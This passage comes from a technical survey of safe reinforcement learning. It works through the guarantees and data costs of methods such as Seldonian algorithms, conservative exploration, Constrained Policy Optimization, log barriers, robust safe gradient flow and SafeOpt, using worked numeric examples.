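Repeating the test raises the chance of a mistake. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds by 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Dividing δ among the rounds, as SPG does among updates, solves the problem. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) limits the failure probability in round i to δ/2ⁱ, so the total never exceeds δ.

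In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the floor at the initial policy's estimated score, so the guarantee was only that no new policy would fall below that. Raising the floor after each success brings the test closer to monotonic improvement. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new driving policy replaces the current one only if its bootstrap lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated score, and later policies are then compared with the new one. The method does not account for error in the current policy's score, so a slightly worse policy can pass if that estimate is too low by chance.

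### Why reweighting fails over long trials

A trial's weight is the product of one factor for each step. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the current policy to take each action in a trial, the weight is 1.1 after one step, 2.6 after 10 and about 13,800 after 100. If it is 0.9 times as likely each time, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003. Real trials mix factors above and below 1, but the weights still spread out as trials get longer. They average 1 over all the trials the current policy could produce, so many tiny weights balance a few enormous ones. A batch with no enormous weights gives an estimate that is far too low.

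Suppose both policies are Gaussian, the candidate shifts the mean command of each of m motors by d standard deviations, and a trial lasts T steps. The average squared weight is then e^(d²mT), and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to it. With d = 0.1, which is 5 millimetres for the cart, the average squared weight is only 2.7 for one motor and 100 steps. It rises to about 22,000 with ten motors and 100 steps, or with one motor and 1,000 steps. An update that reaches TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01 in every state gives 7.4 over 100 steps and about 490 million over 1,000.

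*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that these rare, very large values make confidence intervals hard to estimate. The strict bound lowers any reweighted return above a cap to the cap. This can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, but the bound also subtracts a penalty proportional to the cap. With δ = 0.05 and 800 test trials, the penalty for a cap of 10 is about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a cap of 13,800, reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 1.2 million trials. The strict test therefore stays safe over long trials but rejects nearly every new policy.

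The main remedy is to keep the candidate close to the current policy. Thomas and colleagues do this by mixing the candidate with the current policy. If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the candidate has half the weight in the mixture, the new probability lies between 0.2 and 0.7. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) implemented the test with mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline, in steps of 10%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) changes only some decisions and uses the baseline wherever the learner abstains. Where the two policies agree, the probability ratio is 1 and adds no noise.

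Off-policy evaluation needs a current policy that tries different actions, unlike the fixed rules of the cooling plants. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the future doesn't resemble the past.

### Letting the user define harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the test from reward to any harm the user can measure. They call algorithms with this guarantee *Seldonian*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return either a policy with g ≤ 0 or "No Solution Found". The baseline guarantee is the special case in which g measures the loss of expected return.

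For reinforcement learning, the user only has to score finished trials, for example with −1 if something bad happened, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then tests whether the bad outcome would be more common under a new policy than under the old one. Because collisions are tested separately, the user doesn't have to decide how many points a collision is worth compared with a faster delivery.

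Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tried this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy was a calculator that recommends an insulin dose before each meal, and each trial was one day. The reward penalised low blood sugar, but the Seldonian algorithm also had to pass a separate test that low blood sugar would not become more common. An ordinary algorithm with the same reward but no such test often proposed calculators that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. The Seldonian algorithm used the t-test, so its guarantee was approximate, and neither algorithm was meant for patients.

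The experiment also avoided the long product of ratios. Each day's data came from a calculator whose settings the system had drawn at random, so the weight was the probability of drawing those settings under the new distribution divided by their probability under the old one, regardless of the length of the day. This works well for a device with a few settings, but the problem returns with a neural network. If a policy has 1,000 random parameters and an update shifts the mean of each by 0.1 standard deviations, the factor is again about 22,000. The algorithm also needs a short list of candidates in advance, because it tests all of them on the same data.

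### Running budgets

The tests described so far evaluate one policy at a time, whereas *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) constrains the total expected return. After k trials, the expected returns of the policies used so far must add up to at least (1 − α) · k times the baseline's expected return, where the user chooses the slack α. When earlier policies exceed this minimum, the learner has more room to explore policies that may perform worse.

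If the baseline scores 10 and α is 0.1, each baseline trial adds 1 to the budget. After nine such trials the learner may run a policy that scores 0, because the total of 90 equals the floor of 0.9 · 10 · 10. Letting good trials offset a bad one is sensible for money but a poor rule for collisions. Garcelon and colleagues assume that rewards cannot be negative, but if the same rule allowed a policy with an expected return of −100, the learner could run it after 109 baseline trials. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies a stricter condition that applies to each trial separately, so no policy in this example could score below 9.

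Garcelon and colleagues considered comparing the rewards actually received, but no algorithm can guarantee that these stay above the floor, because even the best policy can earn low rewards by chance. Their algorithm builds a model of the task from all its data, including the baseline's trials. It then proposes a promising policy, estimates its reward pessimistically, and runs it if the total would stay above the floor. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

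In a simulated stock-ordering task, averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm never broke the condition, while the same learner without the condition broke it a significant share of the time early on. The algorithm started slowly because it had to follow the baseline until it had a budget.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and every policy must be able to reach any state from any other. A robot that can fall off a table does not meet the second requirement. Without resets, returning to the baseline may not help at once, because the learner may have reached a state that the baseline would never have entered. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the idea beyond small tasks by estimating returns from other policies' trials. It is therefore likely to have the same problem with weights when trials are long.

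### Milestones

Papini and colleagues built weaker promises into SPG itself, including the milestone constraint, which they tested on a simulated pole-balancing cart. Before each update, the learner works out the permitted drop, Δ, which is the current return minus a fraction λ of the best one so far. It takes a step of 1/L and stops collecting trials once the possible error in the gradient is at most

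Ĝ/2 + LΔ/Ĝ

With Δ = 0, this is SPG's usual requirement that the error be at most half the estimated gradient. Permitting even a small drop in return can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In the earlier control task, with L = 200 and a gradient of length 1, suppose that the current and best returns are both 5 and λ is 0.9. Then Δ is 0.5 and the permitted error rises from 0.5 to 100.5, which cuts the batch from 3.9 million trials to about 100. The step is so short that even a badly wrong gradient could not lower the return by more than 0.5. The batch of 100 excludes the trials needed to estimate the current and best returns, and the saving disappears once the return has fallen to the floor.

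The drop that the fraction permits also depends on where the reward scale starts. With λ = 0.9, a return of 18 may drop by 1.8. If the designer adds 100 to every return, which doesn't change the task, the permitted drop grows to 11.8. Garcelon and colleagues' α has the same weakness, so engineers should work out the permitted drop in the task's own units before choosing λ or α.

### Test runs with the new policy

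Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, take the direct approach and run the new policy. After each update by any policy-gradient method, their learner runs E test trials with the old and new policies and compares the averages. It then chooses by one of three rules:

- Lookback keeps the new policy if its average is at least as high, and otherwise goes back to the old one.
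- Mixup compares the old policy with a blend of the old and new parameters.
- Three-Points tests all three policies and keeps the best.

No weights are involved, so the length of a trial does not matter, and the method also works for policies without randomness.

The proof says that, with probability 1 − δ, no accepted update lowers the true return by more than 2ε if

E ≥ (B²/2ε²) · ln(2K/δ)

where B is the largest possible return, K is the number of updates and ε is the chosen precision. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ten updates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this is about 30,000 test runs for each policy. The main experiments used five. With five runs, the theorem guarantees only that an accepted update loses no more than about 155, when the return can never exceed 100. Ahmed and colleagues reply that this is a worst case and that returns varied much less in practice.

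Small losses can also add up. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the final policy stays within 2ε of the best one seen. Their argument would work if every policy kept its original score, but their algorithm scores the old policy again at every update. Each accepted update could therefore lose up to 2ε, and ten updates could lose up to 20ε.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated control tasks with three learning algorithms, using five random seeds and 100,000 steps of experience per run. Three-Points raised the average final return of DDPG, an algorithm with no built-in limit on how far the policy moves, in all eight tasks. For PPO and TRPO, which already restrict their updates, it raised the return in only three tasks each. In a two-legged walking task, TRPO's return fell from 105 to −28 with Three-Points, and the other two rules also left it below zero. Ahmed and colleagues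 describe the result in that task as "minimal gains". Test runs seem most useful for algorithms that do not already restrict their updates. The paper reports final return, speed and variability, but not how many accepted updates made the policy worse, so its results do not test the guarantee directly.

More test runs helped up to a point. In a simulated hopping task, learning was erratic with 10 or 20 runs, worked best with 50 to 100, and was slower with 200. The main experiments therefore used far fewer runs than the team recommended.

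Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the method suits physical machines because learning is more stable, but all their experiments were simulated, including one with 20 robot arms. With 50 runs per policy, Three-Points would put a real arm through 100 trials of untried behaviour at every update, 50 with the new policy and 50 with the blend. The test rejects a policy only after running it, so it cannot prevent damage during these trials, such as a bent gripper.

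Profiling compares better with ordinary policy-gradient learning, which would run the new policy for its whole next batch anyway. Profiling can limit a bad policy to its test runs, and engineers could stop a test at the first fall. It is much less effective against rare accidents. A policy that hits something in 1% of trials has a 95% chance of getting through five test runs without a collision, and a 61% chance of getting through 50.

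Reweighting could screen out some bad candidates before any test run if the trials are short and the policy has changed little. For a robot with many motors and long trials, engineers usually have to run the new policy to evaluate it, using a harness, a speed limit or an operator to protect the machine.

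## Proofs that keep a separate danger signal under a limit

The Seldonian algorithm checks a finished candidate policy for harm and then accepts or rejects it. A policy-gradient method can also build the check into the update, so the learner never takes a step that makes the policy too dangerous. This requires a measure of danger separate from the reward, and a proof that this measure stays under a limit after every update.

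### The constrained decision problem

If danger is handled as a penalty in the reward, the result can depend heavily on the size of that penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

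The alternative is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. For example, the cost might be 1 if the robot touches the table and 0 otherwise. The expected cost, J_C, is the average over trials of the discounted sum of costs. The learner looks for the policy with the highest J among those that keep J_C at or below a limit d. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

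To protect a hand on the rail, the cart's designer might set the cost to the square of the mean push. The mean push is 2(1 − θ) decimetres in the half of the trials that start off the mark and zero in the rest, so J_C = 2(1 − θ)². A limit of 0.5 allows a mean push of at most 1 decimetre. The policy with the highest return, θ = 0, has a cost of 2, which is over the limit. The best permitted policy is θ = 0.5, with J = −0.5.

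The limit still applies only to an average. A robot that hits the table once in 10% of its trials has the same expected count, 0.1, as a robot that hits it 100 times in 0.1% of them. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. With γ = 0.99, a robot that hits the table at step 460 of every trial has an expected discounted count of about 0.01.

Mestres and colleagues, working on humanoids and drones, prove that a limit on the danger signal can also limit the probability of an accident. Without discounting, if the expected number of unsafe steps per trial is at most 0.1, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 10%. Discounting weakens this result. Their humanoid trials lasted 500 steps with γ = 0.99, and at those settings their formula gives an upper bound of 299%, which is too high to be useful. Guaranteeing 10% again would require a limit about 30 times tighter. They also tried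 limiting the probability directly, but learning tended to stall.

### Penalty weights that adjust during training

*Lagrangian* methods are the most common way to handle constrained problems, according to Magliano and colleagues. The learner follows the gradient of J − λJ_C, where λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. The weight rises in proportion to the excess when the cost is over the limit and falls, but never below zero, when the cost is under it. The designer doesn't have to guess the right weight, but the learner can find it only by trial and error.

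Suppose the cart starts at θ = 1 with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.05, and λ changes by half the excess at each update. λ stays at zero until a policy breaks the limit at the fourth update. The cost then peaks at 1.08, more than twice the limit, and eight policies in a row break the limit before the cost settles towards 0.5.

A large starting weight can prevent this, but in the experiments with CPO (the method in *Constrained Policy Optimization*) it could greatly reduce the return. It also doesn't always work, because the weight falls while the robot behaves safely and may then be too low when the robot learns something new. For example, the simulated four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) state in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the weight starts below its best value, the learner will inevitably break the limit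 during training.

The proofs for Lagrangian methods therefore guarantee less than a robot needs. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, compare several of these proofs and find that most bound only the average violation over the whole run. A run that alternates between zero cost and twice the limit satisfies such a bound. One proof guarantees that the final policy is safe, but not that the earlier policies are.

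### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO calculates the penalty weight afresh at every update. It extends TRPO, using the fact that the performance difference identity holds for costs as well as rewards. Trials of the old policy therefore give a surrogate for the change in cost, G_C, just as they give the surrogate gain, G. The update is

maximise G(π′) subject to J_C(π) + G_C(π′) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

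where δ is the KL limit and not a failure probability.

The surrogate cost has the same weakness as the surrogate gain. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost of 1 for hitting the door frame and a cost limit of 0.05. The bolder policy's true cost is 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18, but the surrogate gives 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02, which is within the limit. The KL limit is meant to rule out policy changes this large.

The paper proves that, after one such update, the new policy's cost satisfies

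J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The excess has the same form as the possible fall in return after a TRPO step. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 it is again about 1,400, although costs of at most 1 per step can add up to only 100. To reduce the excess to 1, the KL limit would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the cart's mean push could then shift by only about 5 micrometres per update.

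The paper also describes a stricter update, which subtracts a penalty from the surrogate gain and adds one to the surrogate cost. Both penalties grow with the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy is safe, this update always has a solution, because the learner can leave the policy unchanged. The update guarantees that the return never falls and the cost never exceeds its limit. But the steps could be very small, as with TRPO's penalty, so CPO uses a limit on the KL divergence instead.

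Like TRPO, the practical algorithm relies on estimates and approximations. It shortens each step until the estimated cost is within the limit, and it adds the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin. If the policy is so far over the limit that no small step can bring it back, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. These precautions are sensible but do not restore the proof. In simulation, CPO usually stayed much closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method did.

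### Log barriers

Another approach makes the limit push the learner away as it gets close. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm of this kind, LB-SGD, for systems whose danger the learner can measure only with noise. Ni and Kamgarpour later proved guarantees for it in constrained decision problems. Instead of J, the learner maximises

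J + η · log(d − J_C)

where d − J_C is the remaining margin and the user chooses η. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. The gradient is ∇J − η∇J_C/(d − J_C), so the barrier works like a penalty whose weight rises as the margin shrinks. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

The repulsion works only if the steps are short enough, as *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes, because a long step can jump straight over the barrier. LB-SGD therefore limits each step so that it uses up at most half of the remaining margin. If the margin is m, the cost changes at a rate of at most b along the step, and the cost has smoothness constant L, the parameters may move by at most

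m/(2b + √(mL))

For the cart, L is 4. At θ = 1 the margin is 0.5 and the cost curve is flat, so θ may move by 0.35, which raises the cost to 0.25 and uses half the margin. The next step can be at most 0.065. Since no step uses more than half of the remaining margin, the cart never reaches the limit.

The barrier also keeps the learner away from the best permitted policy, which often lies on the limit. With η = 0.1, the cart settles at about θ = 0.544, where the cost is 0.42 and J is −0.59 instead of −0.5. A smaller η gives a better final policy but lets the learner get closer to the limit, where it needs much more data.

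LB-SGD needs more data near the limit because it estimates the margin from trials and then divides by the estimate. If the true margin is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the barrier pushes twice as hard as it should. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a bound in which halving the margin multiplies by 16 the number of trials sufficient to estimate the barrier's gradient to the same accuracy. LB-SGD also replaces the estimated margin with a lower confidence bound when it chooses the step.

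The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy in the run stays within the limit. The learner must start from a policy known to be safe. Near the limit, there must also always be some direction in which the cost falls at a rate of at least ℓ; otherwise, the policy can come extremely close to the limit. The theorem also requires bounded scores, which rules out an ordinary Gaussian policy but allows one with clipped actions.

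For a single cost, the batch size in the theorem grows as 1/(η⁴ℓ⁴(1 − γ)¹⁴). With η = 0.1, ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 10³² trials per update, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which is more than any robot or simulator could run. The proof must cover policies that come within about a millionth of the limit, but in practice a policy may stay much further away.

Ni and Kamgarpour also compare the total data needed to come within ε of the best return, assuming the policy class is rich enough. Their bound grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that guarantees only zero average violation. At ε = 0.1, the bounds differ by a factor of 100, again leaving out constants. They attribute the difference to the requirement of safe exploration, but leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce it.

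### Robust safe gradient flow

A barrier affects the learner's updates even when the danger signal is far below the limit, whereas *robust safe gradient flow* changes the ordinary update only when it threatens to break the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés introduced an early version for reinforcement learning, and *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) extended it to off-policy learning. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended the resulting method, RSGF-RL, to handle the biased estimates that PPO and critics produce.

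At each update, the learner solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the direction ξ that is closest to the reward gradient ∇J and satisfies

a(J_C − d) + ∇J_C · ξ + (b/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

and then sets θ ← θ + αξ. The user chooses the positive numbers a and b. When the policy is safe, J_C − d is negative, and its size is the remaining margin. The second term is the rate at which the cost rises along ξ, so the first two terms together allow the cost to rise faster when the margin is large. The third term leaves room for the curvature of the cost. The permitted directions form a ball around −∇J_C/b. If ∇J lies inside the ball, the learner uses it unchanged, and otherwise it uses the nearest point of the ball. A formula gives the answer directly, so the calculation is cheap.

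If the learner knows J_C and the gradients exactly, and α is smaller than both 1/a and b/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the cost, every update from a safe policy leads to another safe policy. For the cart, with a = 1, b = 4 and α = 0.5, updates starting from θ = 1 give 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, each halving the distance to the best permitted policy at 0.5. The cost rises from 0 to 0.125, 0.28 and 0.38, and approaches 0.5 without crossing it.

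When the inequality changes the direction of the update, the result has the same form as a Lagrangian step, ∇J minus a weight times ∇J_C. But the learner computes the weight and step length for the current policy, so it does not have to exceed the limit first to find the right weight.

RSGF-RL can also start from an unsafe policy. If no direction satisfies the inequality, the learner moves in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues first compute an ordinary PPO update and replace it with the RSGF direction only if it violates the inequality.

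### Trials needed to hold the limit

With estimated costs and gradients, RSGF-RL can guarantee only that the policy stays close to the limit. Suppose that the first policy is safe, the estimates are unbiased, and the errors in the estimated cost and in its gradient are each at most τ. No policy then exceeds the limit by more than

τ + τ²/(2a(b − Lα))

Over K updates, this holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is now a failure probability again, if each update uses at least

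N = 2PB² · ln(4P/δ)/τ²

trials. P is the number of parameters, and B is the largest value that any component of the gradient estimate can take in one trial. The cost estimate has a similar but much smaller requirement.

For a neural network with 100,000 parameters, B = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2 · 100,000 · 17.5/0.01, or about 350 million trials per update, which would take a robot 11 years at one second per trial. Estimating the cost to the same accuracy would take only about 1,200 trials, if the cost also lies between −1 and 1. The gradient needs far more trials because the combined error over all 100,000 components has to be below 0.1.

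To keep the total failure probability at 1% over 1,000 updates, δ would have to be 0.00001, and the batch would grow to about 490 million.

The formula is very cautious, because it allows for the worst distribution of trial results that the bounds permit. Mestres and colleagues tested an early version of the method on a simulated navigation task with 10 trials per update, and found that fewer than 0.4% of the policies broke the limit. For the humanoid and drone policies, they ran between 2,048 and 8,192 simulated robots per update, each for only 24 or 32 steps. They acknowledge that neither the number of trials nor the step sizes meet the theorem's conditions.

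More trials alone would not have made the guarantee useful at their settings. For the humanoid, they set a to 0.00002 and b to 1. With τ = 0.1, the second term of the excess is then at least 0.01/0.00004 = 250, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a τ of 0.002 or less, and the batch would grow 2,500-fold to almost 900 billion trials.

Bias in the gradient estimates increases the permitted excess, and more trials do not reduce that bias. The theorem multiplies the bias of each gradient component by √P and adds the result to τ in the squared term. With 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.01 per component adds 3.2 to τ. Even if a and b − Lα are both 1, the permitted excess rises from about 0.1 to more than 5. Mestres and colleagues do not have tight bounds on the bias of their own estimates, which come from PPO and a learned critic.

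The early version of the method appears to have a gap in its proof. The required batch size depends on the estimates, so the learner keeps adding trials and checking whether the batch is large enough, but the proof does not correct for these repeated checks. SPG collects trials in a similar way, and its proof includes the correction. The 2026 proof avoids the problem by fixing τ before the trials begin.

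### Whether the return can fall while the limit holds

An update can satisfy a cost limit and still lower the return. The cart's unlucky batch moved θ from 1 to 1.225, and the cart now pushes away from the mark. Because it pushes gently, the cost is 0.10, under the limit of 0.5.

Under RSGF-RL, the return cannot fall between two safe policies if all the values are exact and the steps are small enough, but it can fall when the learner uses estimates. The formula that gave 350 million trials contains only the cost and its gradient, so a learner could meet the safety condition even with a poor estimate of the reward gradient. A learner that starts over the limit may also have to accept a lower return to become safe. If the cart began at θ = 0.25, with a cost of 1.125, reaching the limit at θ = 0.5 would lower J from −0.125 to −0.5.

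CPO's guarantee on the return is as weak as its guarantee on the cost, and its recovery step ignores the return altogether.

A log barrier can lower the return even with perfect information, because the learner maximises the return plus a barrier term. A cart that starts at θ = 0.51 is within the limit, with J = −0.52. With η = 0.1, the barrier pushes θ back to 0.544, where J = −0.59.

An engineer who wants both guarantees therefore needs reliable estimates of the reward gradient, the danger signal and the danger signal's gradient. The same trials can provide all three, but the batch has to be large enough for whichever guarantee needs more trials, and the failure probability has to cover both guarantees.

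## Proofs for exploring outward from a known safe start

Log barriers and robust safe gradient flow guarantee safety throughout training only if the first policy is already safe. No better proof could remove this requirement. Suppose a cart is on an unfamiliar rail with one end stop missing, and any push towards that side sends it onto the floor. The controller has no information about which side that is. If it always pushes the same way first, the cart falls whenever the stop on that side is missing. If it picks a side at random, the cart falls half the time. It can keep the cart safe by never pushing, but then it learns nothing.

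Without assumptions, safe exploration is "hopeless" according to Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and ill-posed according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Every guarantee in this section therefore assumes a safe start and some regularity, meaning a limit on how much an untried action can differ from what the learner has already seen or modelled. Without such a limit, the learner could not take even a small step away from its start, because the next setting might break the machine.

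### Being able to get back

Proofs about exploration used to assume that a machine can get from any state to any other, and so can undo any mistake. Garcelon and colleagues' proof for running budgets still assumes this. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems violate this assumption and would break before they had explored much. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again.

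They require *returnability* instead. An operator may recall the robot at any moment, perhaps because it is low on fuel. A policy counts as safe if the robot's probability of then getting home is at least a threshold the user chooses, such as 0.99. This probability is an average over possible recall times and over the learner's beliefs about how the machine behaves.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. Labelling each state safe or unsafe ignores how often the robot goes there. If a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses an icy patch, a policy that crosses once meets the 0.99 requirement, but one that crosses 50 times gets stuck in 39% of trials. Requiring only that a way home exists ignores whether the robot knows the way. A robot that must choose between two corridors, one leading home and the other to a stairwell, is in danger if it does not know which is which.

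The learner also cannot rely on its average prediction. Suppose a robot might drive into a hollow where the ground is equally likely to be firm or loose. On firm ground it would climb out at the first attempt, and on loose ground it never would. The average prediction is that each attempt succeeds half the time. Ten attempts would then almost certainly be enough, but the real robot has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

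Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They therefore use the average prediction but subtract a correction wherever the learner is uncertain. For the hollow, this lowers the estimated chance of getting out to zero. If the learner were 90% sure that the ground was firm, the estimate would be 80%. The robot therefore avoids some hollows that the original requirement would allow, but the estimate never exceeds the true chance under the learner's beliefs. Those beliefs have to be right, though, because a learner that starts out nearly certain that loose ground is firm will drive into it.

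### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm by Sui and colleagues, solves a simpler problem. Every test starts afresh with settings that the learner chooses, so it does not have to find its way back. The learner looks for the setting with the best average score, but must never test one whose average is below a floor h. It needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant*, Λ, which is an upper limit on how steeply the score can change. (The smoothness constant L limits how fast the slope changes, while Λ limits the slope itself.)

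The cart's score is J = −2θ². Suppose the floor is −3, the safe start is θ = 1 (where J = −2), and the learner may choose any θ from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.01. The slope is never steeper than 6 in this range. The learner is given this bound, Λ = 6, but not the formula for J.

1. The learner runs a batch of trials at θ = 1 and estimates the score as −2, give or take 0.1. The lower end of this *confidence band* is −2.1.
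2. Since the score can fall by at most 6 per unit of θ, it must stay above −3 for a distance of (−2.1 + 3)/6 = 0.15. The learner certifies every setting from 0.85 to 1.15 as safe.
3. From the certified settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might allow it to certify new ones. It tests whichever of these is most uncertain, and then repeats the process.

The table shows how the certified set grows if the learner always tests the set's left edge, every estimate is exact and every band is ±0.1.

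| Setting tested | Lower end of band | Distance certified | New left-hand edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −2.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | −1.55 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | −0.84 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.46 | −0.20 |

After four tests, the certified set includes the best setting, θ = 0. The steps get longer because better scores leave more room above the floor. The set stops growing on the right at about 1.20, where the lower end of the band reaches −3, while the true limit is 1.22. Each test is a batch of trials, and at θ = 1 it takes about 2,450 trials to shrink a band of two standard errors to ±0.1.

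SafeOpt can need fewer trials because it uses results at one setting to predict the scores at others. It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score at every setting and gives each prediction a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and larger further away. A function called the *kernel* determines how much a result at one setting affects the prediction at another. The band is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

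The proof requires the bands to contain the true score at every setting and in every round. To ensure this, Sui and colleagues extend the band by √β standard deviations on each side, with

β = 2B + 300 · g · ln³(t/δ)

after t tests. Here g measures how much the tests can reveal about the score, and B is an upper limit on the square of the score's *norm*, a measure of how large and jagged a function is relative to the kernel. With δ = 0.05, t = 10 and g = 1, the bands are more than 200 standard deviations wide on each side, which is too wide to be useful. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants all replaced the formula with rules of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations.

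With the full formula, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested setting scores above the floor and, after a finite number of tests, SafeOpt identifies a setting whose score is within ε of the best it could safely reach. If a better setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will not find it.

SafeOpt also needs a finite list of settings. The cart's one parameter has 301 possible values, but three such parameters would have about 27 million combinations. Fiedler and colleagues describe the method as impractical for more than about three parameters, which rules out tuning a neural network's weights directly. They also developed a variant that searches continuous settings and can handle somewhat more parameters.

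### Extending SafeOpt to moving robots

A mobile robot cannot jump directly to any certified state, so it also needs a safe route. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds returnability to SafeOpt's certification, so the robot may enter a certified state only if it can reach it from its current safe set and return through safe states. It would therefore avoid a ledge that is safe to stand on but has no safe way off.

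Their version assumes that each action has a predictable result, but a rover may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random movements and requires a guaranteed way back despite them. It assumes that the robot knows the probability of each movement and that, in its starting set, it always has an action that keeps it safe.

The time needed to compute a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a weighted average of nearby measurements instead. Their program stores running totals for each state and updates only the totals for states near a new measurement, so an update takes no longer after 10,000 measurements than after ten.

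The method needs a finite set of states, known movements, a safe start and a known Lipschitz constant. Given these, it never enters an unsafe state, with probability at least 1 − δ, and it finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. The near-optimality guarantee can be loose, because averaging over neighbouring states introduces an error of up to Λ times the averaging radius, which more data cannot remove. At the settings in the paper's grid experiment, the theorem allows the final policy to fall short by 16 or more, where the highest possible return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

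In a simulation with a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, the new method took 0.79 seconds of computing to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The paper reports that the new method certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the older one. But the map has only 1,600 cells, so the run times are better evidence than the counts. The new method also needs more measurements, according to the paper, and on a real robot those may be a bigger burden than computing time.

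### Learning where a controller is stable

A learner can also explore by building a model of how the machine moves. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) starts with a controller that works in a small *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the controller always brings the machine back to rest. The paper uses a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a measure of energy, to prove that a state is in this region. If the function falls at every step throughout a region bounded by one of its levels, the machine cannot leave that bounded region. Because the learner does not know exactly how the machine moves, the function must fall for every movement that is plausible under the learner's model.

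Suppose a model predicts that a controller will multiply a platform's tilt by 0.6 at each step, and for a current tilt of x degrees this prediction may be wrong by up to 0.04x² degrees. The tilt is certain to shrink if 0.6x + 0.04x² is less than x, which holds below 10 degrees. The learner can try unfamiliar actions in this region as long as they keep the platform inside it. If the new data halve the error bound, the region grows to 20 degrees.

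The theorem guarantees that the estimated region always lies inside the true one, provided the model's confidence bands are valid. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on someone resetting the machine by hand at every time step and on dividing the states into a grid. Both are difficult for a robot with many joints.

### Testing each policy on many possible machines

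Vignola and colleagues avoid the grid by checking whole policies on simulated versions of the machine. Their method, SBSRL, begins with a rough model, such as a simulator, and uses a Gaussian process to represent its errors. The proofs make the following assumptions:

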